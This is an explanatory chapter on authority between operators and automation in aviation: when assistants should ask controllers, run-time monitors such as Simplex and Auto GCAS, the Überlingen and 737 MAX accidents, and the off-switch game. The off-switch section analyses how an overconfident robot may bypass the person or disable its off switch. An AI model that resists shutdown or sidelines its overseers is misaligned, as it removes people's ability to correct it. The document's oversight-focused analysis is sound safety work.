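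In one test, the assistant, acting from a neighbouring sector, contacted the controller to coordinate a route close to the border. The controller was in the position of the neighbour SAS123's controller would have to call. The participants thought the idea was workable but that the request gave too much detail, because the traffic was in someone else's sector and they were not interested in how it had come about.

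In the other test, the assistant offered to take charge of one aircraft and resolve its conflicts with three others. The participants had little use for a description of this traffic because it was in their own sector and they already knew about it. They wanted to know what the assistant would take into account and how it would react if one of the other aircraft changed its route.

These reactions complicate the idea of matching a request to the controller's level of thinking, because a designer also has to know what the controller already knows. The same traffic details were unnecessary in both tests, but for different reasons, and the second test lacked information about the assistant itself. The results are only opinions, and the researchers did not measure how quickly the controllers answered or how the requests affected their other work.

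The workshop participants designed a third version themselves. A controller would tell the assistant to watch an aircraft and report when a direct route became clear of a restricted area. The wait can last up to 30 minutes. The controller would then need about 10 seconds to check the route for conflicts. Two short exchanges would replace a long period of checking. The assistant would still interrupt the controller, but with information the controller had asked for.

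*Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Hurter, 2026) addresses workload with a strategy that delegates non-critical support tasks to a digital assistant according to the traffic, the controller's task load and the controller's readiness. The strategy uses short-term predictions as well as current values. This makes sense for requests too, because a controller who is free now may be very busy by the time a request needs an answer.

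### What a request should contain

The second version of the SAS123 request is better than the first, but it leaves out some information the controller needs. This table gives a fuller version. The figures in the last two rows are invented.

| Part of the request | For SAS123 |
|---|---|
| The proposed action | Turn slightly right |
| The limit it would cross | 1.7 nautical miles closer to the neighbouring sector than the rule allows |
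| What the system has checked | No conflicting traffic detected in that sector |
| What the exception would gain | 3 nautical miles less flying than the left turn |
| The deadline and the default | Answer by 10:12, or SAS123 turns left |

Nylin and colleagues' wording describes the right turn as optimal but doesn't include how many miles it saves. Saving three miles might justify a call to the neighbour, but saving a third of a mile probably wouldn't. The controller can tell from the deadline whether there is time to finish something else first, and from the default what the system will do without a reply, so a controller who is content with the left turn can ignore the request.

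A request can also include the system's reasons without the kind of detail that the workshop participants found unnecessary. For example, the system can tell the controller that the left turn is longer, instead of listing the speeds and headings of both aircraft and leaving the controller to work that out. The data can stay one click away for anyone who doubts the conclusion.

How the system sends a request also matters. Controllers who space aircraft on final approach spend much of their time talking by radio, and Huber, Balser and colleagues point out that a spoken request can interrupt them. They propose written messages that controllers can read when they are ready, phrased to match how controllers think about the traffic. A written message suits a case like SAS123, where there are minutes to spare and a safe default, but it would be a poor way to report an imminent collision because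 the controller might not read it in time.

### The cost of asking too often

Every request takes some of the operator's attention, even if the answer is obvious. In the example with a constant penalty for delay, asking was worth 7.5 points and acting alone was worth 6. If the interruption itself loses the operator more than 1.5 points, the system should act alone, even though the operator would have made a better decision.

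Requests also delay one another. Suppose an operator needs two minutes on average to deal with a request, and so can answer 0.5 a minute. If requests arrive at random and some take much longer than others, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time to a reply, including time in the queue:

mean reply time = 1 ÷ (requests answered per minute when busy − requests arriving per minute)

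With 18 requests an hour, or 0.3 a minute, the mean reply time is 1 ÷ (0.5 − 0.3) = 5 minutes, as in the example. With 24 an hour, it is 1 ÷ (0.5 − 0.4) = 10 minutes. A third more requests doubles the wait and takes it past the 8-minute limit, so asking is now worse on average than acting alone. A system that judges each request separately won't detect this, because it leaves out the delay its request causes to the others. Robotaxis have had this kind of backlog when many asked for help at once.

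How often a system asks is not a reliable sign of how cautious it is. When Scerri and colleagues varied the penalty for changing a meeting, Friday planned to ask most often when the penalty was moderate. When it was small, mistakes did little harm, so Friday could decide alone. When it was very large, Friday could safely decide to leave the meeting as it was. A similar peak appeared when they varied the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting. But when that penalty was high, Friday acted alone because waiting for an answer would do too much harm, even though its own decision was likely to be poor.

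Mirsky and colleagues warn that repeated requests for approval can burden users. They can also make the answers worse. If an operator gets so many requests that they start approving everything without reading it, their decision is worth no more than the system's own (6 points in the example), and asking only adds delay and interruption. The robot that sorted toy food for Ren and colleagues needed help in 92% of its trials, which is tolerable in an experiment but would encourage this habit over a long working day.

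None of these studies measured how much a request slows down the operator's other work, or how the quality of answers changes as requests become more frequent. The penalty a calculation assigns to an interruption is therefore mostly a guess, and designers should check whether a different guess would change the result. Scerri and colleagues did this for the other penalties in Friday's calculation. Small changes around their chosen values made little difference to when Friday would ask, but small changes around some other values made a large difference.

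### Handing over the whole task

When the system asks about SAS123, the controller makes one decision and the automation keeps managing the traffic. In a handover, according to Nylin and colleagues, the person taking over has to understand both the situation and how the automation was dealing with it, which may take longer than handling the situation without automation from the start. Someone who has been out of the loop for a long time will probably need longer still. This is a good reason for the system to ask a narrow question instead of handing over whenever a question is enough.

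Permission doesn't help when the system has no option it can carry out competently. If the blood drone's camera fails as it comes in to land, a person has to land it, even if the drone is allowed to use the car park. But as Mirsky and colleagues point out, escalation doesn't work if the person lacks the context, time or expertise to deal with the problem. Suppose the operator needs 40 seconds to understand what is happening and 20 seconds to act. If the drone must be on the ground in 45 seconds, handing over control leaves it without a competent pilot for most of that time.

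The drone should therefore make itself safe first if it can. It might climb away from the buildings and circle, then tell the operator what has failed and how long the battery will last. It should keep flying until the operator confirms the takeover, just as an air traffic controller stays responsible for an aircraft until the next controller accepts it. Friday's plans often followed a similar order, with a postponement before the question.

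The drone can circle only as long as its battery lasts. If it can reach an open field and land there without its camera, it can do so and then ask for help. The samples will be late, but the drone can wait much longer for an answer because waiting no longer risks a crash.

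## What keeps the system inside its limits if its judgement fails?

After a camera failure, the blood drone can climb away and circle only if it detects the failure. Checking permissions, estimating confidence and deciding when to ask also depend on the drone's own software. If that software has a fault, the drone may fly into the closed zone while its log shows it obeying every rule.

A limit is stronger when a separate component enforces it. Suppose the drone's route planner is a neural network that has learned to weigh delay, battery and noise. Its map shows the closed zone, but an unusual combination of inputs could still produce a route through the zone, and nobody can test every combination. A small program between the planner and the motors can block any command that would take the drone into the zone, however the planner arrived at it.

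Engineers call this run-time assurance. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out that the small program does not become harder to verify as the planner grows more complex, and that engineers need not verify it again when they update the planner. Testing the planner alone would hardly be enough, because commercial aviation counts a failure as "extremely improbable" only if it happens less than once in a billion flight hours, and one aircraft would need about 114,000 years to fly that many hours. Hobbs and colleagues still want designers to have some confidence in the planner.

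### The Simplex design

The Simplex design is the best-known arrangement of this kind. In their paper *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name to a 1998 paper and the aerospace version to the computer scientist Lui Sha, who in 2001 described the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity". The standards organisation ASTM International later turned the idea into an aircraft standard, F3269, whose current edition is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021).

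| Part | Name in the standard | On the blood drone |
|---|---|---|
| Complex controller | Complex function | The learned route planner |
| Backup controller | Recovery function | Brakes to a hover, then lands at an agreed site |
| Monitor | Safety monitor | Checks whether the backup could still keep the drone out of the zone |
| Switch | RTA switch | Passes one controller's commands to the motors |

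The standard adds an input manager, which checks data before the monitor uses it. On the drone, it might compare the satellite position with the distance the drone should have covered at its measured speed. Without this check, a positioning error near tall buildings could cause both the planner and the monitor to use the wrong position.

ASTM wrote the standard mainly for uncrewed aircraft. The standard allows a manufacturer to use a complex controller that lacks the usual certification evidence, such as a machine-learning system or a part from the car industry, as long as verified components bound its behaviour. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, those components must meet the level of assurance that the complex controller would otherwise have needed.

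The backup only has to maintain or restore safety, not do the planner's whole job. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this difference as fundamental to Simplex. The drone's backup, for example, cannot deliver blood. But it must work wherever the planner operates, and Nagarajan and colleagues require both a monitor and a backup for every operating condition. If the backup cannot brake reliably in winds above 10 metres a second, the designers must either improve it or rule out flying in such winds, even if the planner handles them well.

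### Switching in time and switching back

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule as a short formula. In words, the monitor predicts where the complex controller's command would take the system in the next time step, and then applies this test:

- If the predicted state is safe, the command goes through unchanged.
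- Otherwise, the backup's command replaces it.

"Safe" here has to mean that the backup could still recover. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles an hour, two feet from a wall. It hasn't hit anything yet, but braking can't prevent the crash.

The blood drone flies at 1 km a minute, or about 17 metres a second. If it can brake at 4 metres per second squared, it needs 35 metres to stop. If the monitor runs every half second, the drone can cover another 8 metres before the backup starts, and its position may be wrong by 10 metres. The monitor therefore has to switch to the backup at least 53 metres from the zone. If it waited until the drone reached the edge, the drone would stop well inside the zone. This is why the standard distinguishes the bound, the edge of the zone, from the trigger threshold, where the monitor acts. Any crossing of the bound counts as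 a failure of the whole arrangement, including the backup.

The monitor can look up the safe states in a table that engineers worked out beforehand, or simulate the backup during the flight. Simulation handles a changing situation better, such as a zone that grows, but becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs. The simulation can stop once the backup reaches a condition that the system can maintain, such as a car being parked or an aeroplane flying in a circle. The drone can hover safely only while its battery lasts, so its simulation should include the landing.

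Air traffic controllers use a similar principle. They issue each clearance so that aircraft will stay separated without further instructions, which leaves doing nothing available as a backup.

The monitor can also hand control back too soon. If it does so as soon as the drone has stopped outside the zone, and the planner still has a route through the zone, the planner will set off again, the backup will brake again, and the drone will jerk back and forth at the edge. Hobbs and colleagues call this arrangement unlatched. In a latched one, the backup keeps control until the system meets a separate release condition, such as flying for a fixed time, reaching a particular position or having a person assess the problem. A short wait is enough if a gust pushed the drone towards the zone, but if the planner has a fault, it makes more sense to wait for the operator.

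### Control barrier functions

A Simplex monitor leaves the complex controller alone until the backup is needed and then replaces it completely, which can be abrupt. A control barrier function tightens the restrictions gradually. It starts with a margin, h, which is positive inside the limit and zero at the limit. The system must keep h at or above zero, and it does so by obeying a condition on how fast h may shrink:

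rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

The constant α sets how quickly the system may use up its margin. Suppose a vehicle is 500 metres from a boundary, h is the distance in metres, and α is 0.1 per second. The vehicle may then approach the boundary at no more than 0.1 × 500 = 50 metres a second. At 250 metres, the limit is 25 metres a second. If the vehicle always approaches as fast as the condition allows, it will be 184 metres away after ten seconds and 68 metres after twenty, and it will never reach the boundary.

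The next table compares this with a vehicle that relies on braking at the last possible moment, at 5 metres per second squared.

| Distance to the boundary | Highest speed under the barrier condition | Highest speed at which full braking still works |
|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 50 m/s | 71 m/s |
| 250 m | 25 m/s | 50 m/s |
| 100 m | 10 m/s | 32 m/s |
| 10 m | 1 m/s | 10 m/s |

An ideal Simplex monitor, with no delays or errors to allow for, would let the vehicle continue at 50 metres a second until it was 250 metres from the boundary, then make it brake as hard as possible. Under the barrier condition, the vehicle starts to slow at 500 metres and brakes less and less as it gets closer. The ride is smoother, but the vehicle spends longer near the boundary.

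The condition restricts only commands that would break it. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the software usually picks the permitted command closest to the controller's. A vehicle approaching the boundary at 30 metres a second would therefore move normally until it was 300 metres away, and one heading away from the boundary would not be restricted.

The constant α has to suit the vehicle's braking ability. If α is 0.2, the condition allows the vehicle to approach at 100 metres a second from 500 metres away. Braking at 5 metres per second squared, the vehicle would need 1,000 metres to stop, so it would cross the boundary despite having met the condition until then. Designers can reduce α, or define h to include the stopping distance as well as the position.

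Researchers disagree about how smooth these filters are in practice. Hobbs and colleagues say they eliminate the rapid switching, or chatter, that can affect Simplex designs, but require more computation. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chattering among the filters' problems and describes Simplex as more suitable where computing power and time are short. That paper argues for a new Simplex design, but both sources raise the filters' computational demands as a drawback.

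### Automatic ground collision avoidance

In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

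Auto GCAS is a Simplex design with a person as the complex controller. Its designers gave it three priorities, in this order:

1. Do no harm. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, and the system doesn't start one during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, or when a component it relies on has failed.
2. Do not impede the pilot. It doesn't intervene during landings, and the pilot can choose a smaller safety buffer for low flying or switch the system off.
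3. Avoid collisions.

It makes sense to put the system's purpose last because during normal flight, which is nearly all the time, the only danger to the pilot is that the system will make a mistake. Air Combat Command, the part of the US Air Force that trains and equips its fighter units, also wants the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground.

The software decides when to take over by repeatedly predicting the path of one fixed recovery, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull, and comparing it with a digital map of the terrain, plus a buffer. To decide how long the system could wait, the designers ran a study in 1995 in which pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. They used the results to set the threshold at 1.5 seconds before the point at which a recovery would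 just scrape the ground. An alert pilot would already have acted by then, so a later takeover is unlikely to be a nuisance. The system gives back control as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain.

A single standard manoeuvre is less efficient than one calculated for each situation, but engineers can verify it in advance and pilots already know it from training. Hobbs and colleagues report that this familiarity made pilots view the system very favourably.

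The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, though the laboratory's figure may be older. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch repeated the higher count when announcing that Israeli F-16s would get the system. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy also plans to install it on two types of jet.

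These counts depend on a judgement that each aircraft would otherwise have crashed. That judgement is easy to accept when the pilot was unconscious, but harder to establish when the pilot might have pulled up a moment later. The counts also leave out needless recoveries. Even so, according to Lockheed Martin, flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, and no other run-time monitor described here has a comparable record in service.

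### Monitors around learned flight controllers

Aircraft have begun to fly with controllers that are much harder to verify than an ordinary autopilot. AIAA's *Air Force Demonstrates Missile Evasion Using Onboard Tactical AI* (2026) reports that US test pilots used AI aboard an experimental fighter to evade a simulated missile. The president of General Atomics attributed the April 2026 crash of an uncrewed YFQ-42 to its newly designed, high-performance autopilot, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*.

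*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* describes NeuroSymLand, a drone landing system that converts a neural network's output about the ground into symbols with probabilities attached. Software uses these symbols to assess safety before the drone acts on a landing decision. This makes the decision easier to check, but the learned model that produces the symbols may still be wrong about the scene. The paper therefore argues for a verified backup and for making the learned controller's authority depend on a monitor.

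*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent flight results. The system, Guardrails, ran on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that an AI pilot can also fly. In these tests, in September 2024, a human pilot flew the aircraft and deliberately tried to break the limits.

The backup was a level 180-degree turn. Guardrails continually simulated this turn and calculated the smallest margin the aircraft would have during it. It then blended the pilot's command with the backup's in a weighted average, as in shared control. The backup's weight is close to 0 when the margin is large and rises to 1 as the margin falls to zero. Because the backup has all the weight at the edge of the safe region, Guardrails avoids the radio mast problem, in which the average of two safe commands is unsafe. It uses the theory of control barrier functions but replaces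 the usual condition with the blend, which takes less computation.

| Limit | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | Commands stayed within the limit, but the measured load exceeded it by fractions of a g |
| Between 18,700 and 22,700 feet | Tried to climb and dive through the limits | The aircraft stayed inside but bounced gently near the limits |
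| A boundary on the map | Tried to roll towards it for about 25 seconds | The aircraft flew along the boundary without crossing it |
| All three kinds at once | Attacked them repeatedly for ten minutes | The aircraft kept to the boundary and the altitude floor, with slight g overshoots |

Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes. The overshoots are small, but they show that a guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model behind it. The model treated the aircraft as a single point, left out wind and simplified how quickly the controls respond. The bouncing happened because control shifted rapidly between the pilot and the backup. A stronger backup would have reduced it, but the researchers preferred to leave the pilot more authority.

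A hostile pilot is a demanding substitute for a faulty AI, but a learned controller might fail in ways that a person wouldn't. For example, it might reverse its commands many times a second, which these tests did not cover.

### Limits that a monitor cannot check

A monitor enforces only the conditions it is given. In some of the VISTA tests, the aircraft rapidly lost speed while Guardrails was keeping its height, position and g-load within limits. Nobody had included a speed limit, and the model left out changes in airspeed. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack. Such omissions are easier to fix after a test than to foresee. In *Assured Autonomy*, a report on a series of workshops, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) call the lack of clear, usable requirements a significant bottleneck for verifying new kinds of autonomous system.

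The air ambulance on the playing field is a harder case. The drone's monitor could enforce a distance from the helicopter if it had the helicopter's position, but it couldn't enforce "keep away from places where rescuers may need to land" until someone turned that rule into coordinates. In the air traffic example, a monitor could easily keep SAS123 2.5 nautical miles from the sector border. If the neighbouring controller then approved an exception, someone would have to enter it in the monitor, or the monitor would block a turn that both controllers wanted.

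Sometimes designers can measure only a substitute for the condition that matters. Garmin Autoland, which can land an aircraft without a pilot's help, first activated in service in December 2025, when it took over a Beechcraft King Air after the cabin lost pressure. AIN (2026) reports that the system engaged because the cabin altitude had passed a safe level, a sign that the pilots may soon be unconscious. The pilots were still conscious but decided to leave it engaged.

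Statistical monitors can help where nobody can write an exact condition. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes one for test flights, in which pilots make aggressive manoeuvres in aircraft whose behaviour is only partly known. It learns from simulated flights and warns the pilot when trouble is likely. Its calibration depends on the simulated flights resembling the real ones, so, as with other conformal methods, it may not hold when conditions change.

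A monitor can also act when it shouldn't. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a navigation fault must not cause Auto GCAS to roll upside down and pull towards the ground. Protective automation acting on bad sensor data has contributed to fatal airliner crashes. Even a harmless false alarm can make operators stop using a monitor. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

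A less sensitive monitor may therefore save more lives. Suppose one version would prevent 98% of ground collisions when it's on, but its false alarms lead pilots to turn it off for a tenth of their flying time. If collisions are equally likely with it on or off, it prevents about 88% of them. A version with smaller buffers would prevent more if it stopped 95% of collisions and pilots always left it on.

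## Who has the final say when operator and system disagree?

A pilot who switches off a collision monitor has overruled it before any emergency begins. Disagreements are harder to resolve in flight, when a person and a machine conflict and only seconds remain. In one fatal collision, a crew followed a person's instruction instead of a machine's better advice. In two later crashes, a machine working from false data kept undoing what the pilots did.

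### Two orders, seven seconds apart

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 passenger jet were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both had a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which works independently of controllers on the ground. When a collision threatens, TCAS gives the crew a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. If both aircraft have TCAS, one crew receives an advisory to climb and the other receives one to descend.

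One controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft, as well as an Airbus on a different frequency at a second workstation. Technicians had put the radar into a reduced mode for maintenance, which removed a visual warning that would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. A controller in Karlsruhe noticed the danger but could not get through by phone. Germany's accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructed what followed in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

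| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledge it |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew report their descent, but the controller does not notice the message |
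| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide, both descending |

All 71 people on board died. In the Tupolev's cockpit, the copilot had pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb, and the pilot in command had answered that the controller was guiding them down.

The controller's instruction came too late to keep the required separation, but BFU found that it would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. TCAS would presumably have prevented it too, if both crews had followed its advisories. It was therefore more important for both crews to follow the same source than to choose the better one.

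There were still good reasons to prefer TCAS. It gave the two aircraft compatible advice, whereas the controller did not know that the Boeing was descending and could not have seen the descent on radar before 21:35:12. The controller also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was on their left.

The rules at the time did not make this priority clear. The Tupolev's operations manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important protection against collisions. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, and international procedures left pilots free to use their best judgement. The BFU agreed in principle that the pilot should make the final decision, but added that the pilot "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give".

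### A narrow priority for the machine

Three months after the collision, the German investigators asked the International Civil Aviation Organization to require pilots to follow a resolution advisory whatever the controller says. European rules now require this. Under the British version, UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, pilots must follow the advisory immediately unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

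Under the same rule, once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to alter the aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". The controller also stops being responsible for separating that aircraft from others affected by the manoeuvre. The controller becomes responsible again when they acknowledge that the aircraft has returned to its clearance, or when the crew acknowledge a new one. This follows the principle that nobody should be responsible for more than they have authority over.

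Outside these few moments, the controller has the final say. *ACAS Bulletin 22* describes pilots who ignored a controller's instructions after only a traffic warning, or after seeing another aircraft on the TCAS display, and treats their manoeuvres as unnecessary. Crews also make the opposite mistake of disregarding an advisory. EASA's *ACAS II* warns that they may read some manuals as permission to do so if they can see the other aircraft. The Tupolev's crew believed they had the Boeing in sight, and seconds before the collision their navigator said it would pass beneath them.

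A TCAS instruction has priority over the air traffic controller's, but pilots still fly the manoeuvre themselves and can refuse one that would endanger the aircraft.

### The 737 MAX and the limits it lacked

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX pushed the nose down without the pilots' approval when a sensor indicated a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. It acted in manual flight by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail.

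On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with an angle-of-attack sensor that was wrong by about 21 degrees. MCAS, an automated flight-control function, repeatedly pushed the nose down, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, false readings triggered the same function on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, killing 157 people.

The pilots could counter MCAS by using a switch on the control column to move the stabiliser back. But releasing the switch reset MCAS, so it pushed the nose down again after five seconds if the sensor still gave a false high reading.

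The review that the FAA (2020) published when it let the aircraft return to service matches each weakness to a change.

| What was missing | What happened without it | What the redesign added |
|---|---|---|
| A check on the input | One faulty sensor could activate MCAS | Software that compares both sensors and guards against a false reading |
| A limit on repetition | MCAS acted again each time the pilots corrected it | One activation for each high reading, until the angle returns to low |
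| A limit on total movement | Fixed steps added up until the pilots could not hold the nose up with the control column | A stop that leaves the pilots enough control over the nose |
| A monitor on the commands | A rare computer fault could also move the stabiliser, and safety depended on a quick response | A cross-check between computers that shuts down wrong commands |
| A working alert | The warning that the sensors disagreed appeared only if the airline had chosen an optional display | The warning as standard |

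The limit on how far the revised MCAS can move the stabilizer in total comes closest to giving pilots the final say. The system can still activate without their permission, and can still do so in error, but they can now overcome it by pulling back on the control column.

Pilots of the original aircraft could stop MCAS by cutting off the stabiliser's electric trim, and another Lion Air crew had done so when they met the same fault on the flight before the accident. The next morning's crew had the same switches but did not recognise the problem among several simultaneous alerts, and their manual did not mention MCAS. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing had followed official guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer.

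Investigators disagree about how much the crews could have done. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) notes that the Indonesian report listed nine contributing factors, including reliance on a single sensor. The Ethiopian investigators' report on the second crash, EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), blamed repeated nose-down commands caused by false sensor data, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accepted that MCAS had acted on false data but argued that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures of the time, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. The NTSB also noted that Boeing had told airlines about MCAS four months before the crash, and attributed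 the sensor's failure to an impact, probably with a bird.

The American argument may be right about what the pilots could have done, but it is a weak defence of the design, because a final say is worth little if pilots can use it only by diagnosing an unfamiliar fault in seconds. The FAA now requires that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system not depend on how quickly the crew carry out an emergency procedure.

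### The off-switch game

Both accidents raise the question of when a machine that wants what its operator wants should let the operator overrule it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, gave this question a simple mathematical form. A robot is considering an action and can do one of three things:

- act at once, bypassing the person
- propose the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it or switch the robot off
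- switch itself off, which is worth 0.

As in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the robot tries to maximise the result's value to the person, but only the person knows that value.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the robot acts alone, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If it waits for a person who never errs, the person allows the good action and blocks the bad one:

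0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is worth 4 points more by the robot's own standard, even without a rule requiring it to obey. The person's decision is valuable because it gives the robot information. If lightning were equally likely to disable the robot whether its action was good or bad, the robot would learn nothing and gain nothing by exposing itself to the risk.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, for a robot, deferring to a fully rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks its action could turn out either good or bad.

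Real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, they block some good actions and allow some bad ones:

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 only while e is below 0.4. The robot would be wrong 40% of the time if it acted alone, so when the possible gain and loss are equal, it should defer to anyone who is wrong less often than it is.

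| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting alone | Value of deferring to a faultless person | Defer if the person's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Never strictly better |

When an action could be disastrous, even a confident robot has a strong reason to ask first. Suppose the action is 95% likely to be good, but a bad result is worth −100 instead of −10. Acting alone is then worth 4.5, and deferring is worth 9.5 − 14.5e, where e is the probability that the person is wrong. The robot should therefore defer even to a person who is wrong 34% of the time.

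### Objections to the game, and replies

The most obvious objection is that some people shouldn't have the off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not have an off button the child can use. The model supports this conclusion because the toddler's error rate is far too high.

Assuming a fixed error rate may underrate adults' judgment, though. In a second version of the game, the person errs mostly when little is at stake. For example, someone who chooses wrongly 12% of the time when 10 points are at stake might do so 45% of the time when only 1 point is. Most of this person's mistakes do little harm, so deferring to the person is better than the overall error rate suggests. It is doubtful that people behave this way in real emergencies, since a crew facing many alarms may err most when the stakes are highest.

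A more serious problem is that the robot uses its own estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. Suppose it estimates a 95% chance that an action is good when the true chance is 60%, and the person errs 10% of the time. By the robot's calculation, acting alone is worth 9 and deferring is worth 8.5, so it acts. The true values are 2 for acting alone and 5 for deferring, and the robot has excluded the person in the kind of case where the person would have helped most.

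*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) gives a similar warning for a version of the problem in which the person first communicates a preference and the robot uses machine learning to estimate what the person values. When the person is only partly rational, the robot keeps its off switch only if its estimate includes some uncertainty, so a robot whose model produces a single best guess may disable the switch.

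Designers again need to calibrate the robot's confidence to the evidence, since making it doubt everything would not solve the problem. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes how a robot that is too certain has little reason to let an irrational person switch it off, while one that is too uncertain defers so often that it is of little use. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty did more harm when the robot had more actions to choose from.

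The original game also happens only once, and the robot can learn more only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. In a longer relationship, the robot might also see less reason to defer as it learns more about its operator.

One reply is that a well-informed robot would rarely need correcting, but this helps only if what the robot has learned is true. A safer approach is to make the off switch a separate mechanism, like a run-time monitor, and use the game only to decide when the robot should ask.

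MCAS was designed as if a single sensor could never be wrong, although it did not calculate whether to defer to the pilots. Giving TCAS priority passes the game's test, because a crew or controller with less information and little time is probably wrong more often than the system.

### What regulators require

EASA's guidance on AI, a concept paper whose second issue appeared in 2024, sorts systems according to how much authority the human user keeps.

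| Class | What the AI does | The user's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather and analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Supports the user's decisions | Full |
| 2A: cooperation | Decides and acts on tasks that the user directs | Full |
| 2B: collaboration | Decides and acts under the user's supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts by itself, with safeguards | Limited, when the system raises an alert |
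| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

The most important boundary for air traffic control is between 2A and 2B. According to Hurter, a collaborating system can adjust strategies and the division of tasks in real time, and it must keep communicating and maintain a shared picture of the situation. Authority can therefore shift during the work, so both sides always need to know who owns which task.

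The digital assistant that Hurter describes deliberately stops short of this. In its manual mode, it monitors and informs the controller. In a second mode, it recommends an action and waits for the controller to confirm it. In the most active mode, it starts the action and notifies the controller, who can veto it. The controller handles separation and conflict resolution in every mode, so a missed veto can affect only a non-critical task.

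The concept paper is guidance, not law. In November 2025, EASA published its first formal proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in aviation, aimed at the assistance and teaming classes, not the most autonomous one.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets a broader duty. It requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. In aviation, the Act works mainly through the sector's own rules, which must take the Act's requirements into account.

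The Act originally set these duties to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as recruitment, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, respectively.

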